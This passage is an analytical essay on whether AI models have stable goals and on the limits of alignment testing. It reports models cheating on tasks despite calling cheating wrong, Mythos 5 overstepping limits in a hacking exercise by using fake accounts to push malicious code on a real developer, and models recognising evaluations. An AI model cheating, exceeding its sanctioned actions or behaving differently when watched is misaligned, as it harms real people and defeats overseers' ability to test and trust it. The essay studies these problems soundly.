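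By Armstrong's test, a final goal is something an agent reaches from many different starting positions. Cheating and honesty both fail that test in these experiments, because a sentence in the instructions or a colleague's example can reverse either one. The models may have a final goal that explains both behaviors, such as finishing tasks in whatever way seems acceptable, or they may have no stable final goal, and the rates fit either explanation.

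A model's statements about its values aren't conclusive evidence of what it values. In AISI's cheating tests, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some considered in their written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In one run, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations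 where, if the researchers asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. A questionnaire like the one in *Utility Engineering* would have recorded only that answer. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though less often.

Tests are also less informative if the model recognises them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If a model suspected a test in 96% of scenarios and behaved perfectly in all of them, a measured failure rate of 3.1% could mean that it failed in about 78% of the remaining scenarios (3.1 / 4). This is a worst case that combines figures from two different tests, and a model may suspect a test without behaving differently, but the calculation shows that a low failure rate can be weak evidence by itself.

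Nobody knows how much awareness of being tested changes models' behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic found test awareness connected to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, but gave little or no estimate of how it changed the model's behaviour. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI have disagreed about how much of the improvement in behaviour in Claude models newer than Mythos 5 comes from training and how much from the models' awareness of being tested. The evaluation organisation Apollo Research (2026) wants outside testers to have access to models' internals so that they can detect awareness that a model doesn't put into words. Bostrom's treacherous turn is now a practical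 problem for testing existing models, though none of these results shows that a model is hiding a long-term goal.

All of these models also have much the same origin, since developers train them on human writing and then train them to be helpful and harmless. Comparing them is a bit like studying whether intelligence goes with kindness by testing the members of one large family who all went to the same school. Even a perfect correlation among them might not hold for a future AI that learned mostly from trial and error in simulated worlds.

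This limits what the models can show about the argument in *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis*. The essay speculates that an AI with thousands of competing goals would be safer than one with a single goal, because it would have to weigh them against one another before doing anything drastic. Today's models are a rough test of this, since they have learned from human writing to take many things into account. They do weigh moral considerations, but the models that reasoned about cheating and then cheated show that this doesn't guarantee restraint. The more capable models in *Utility Engineering* mostly disliked coercive power, which supports the essay. But that dislike could have come straight from human writing or from harmlessness training, whereas the essay claims that values emerge from the pursuit of goals. AlphaZero, which learned chess without human games, ranks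 positions very well and has shown no sign of morality, though it has only one narrow task. A proper test would need a general agent that had learned without human writing or harmlessness training.
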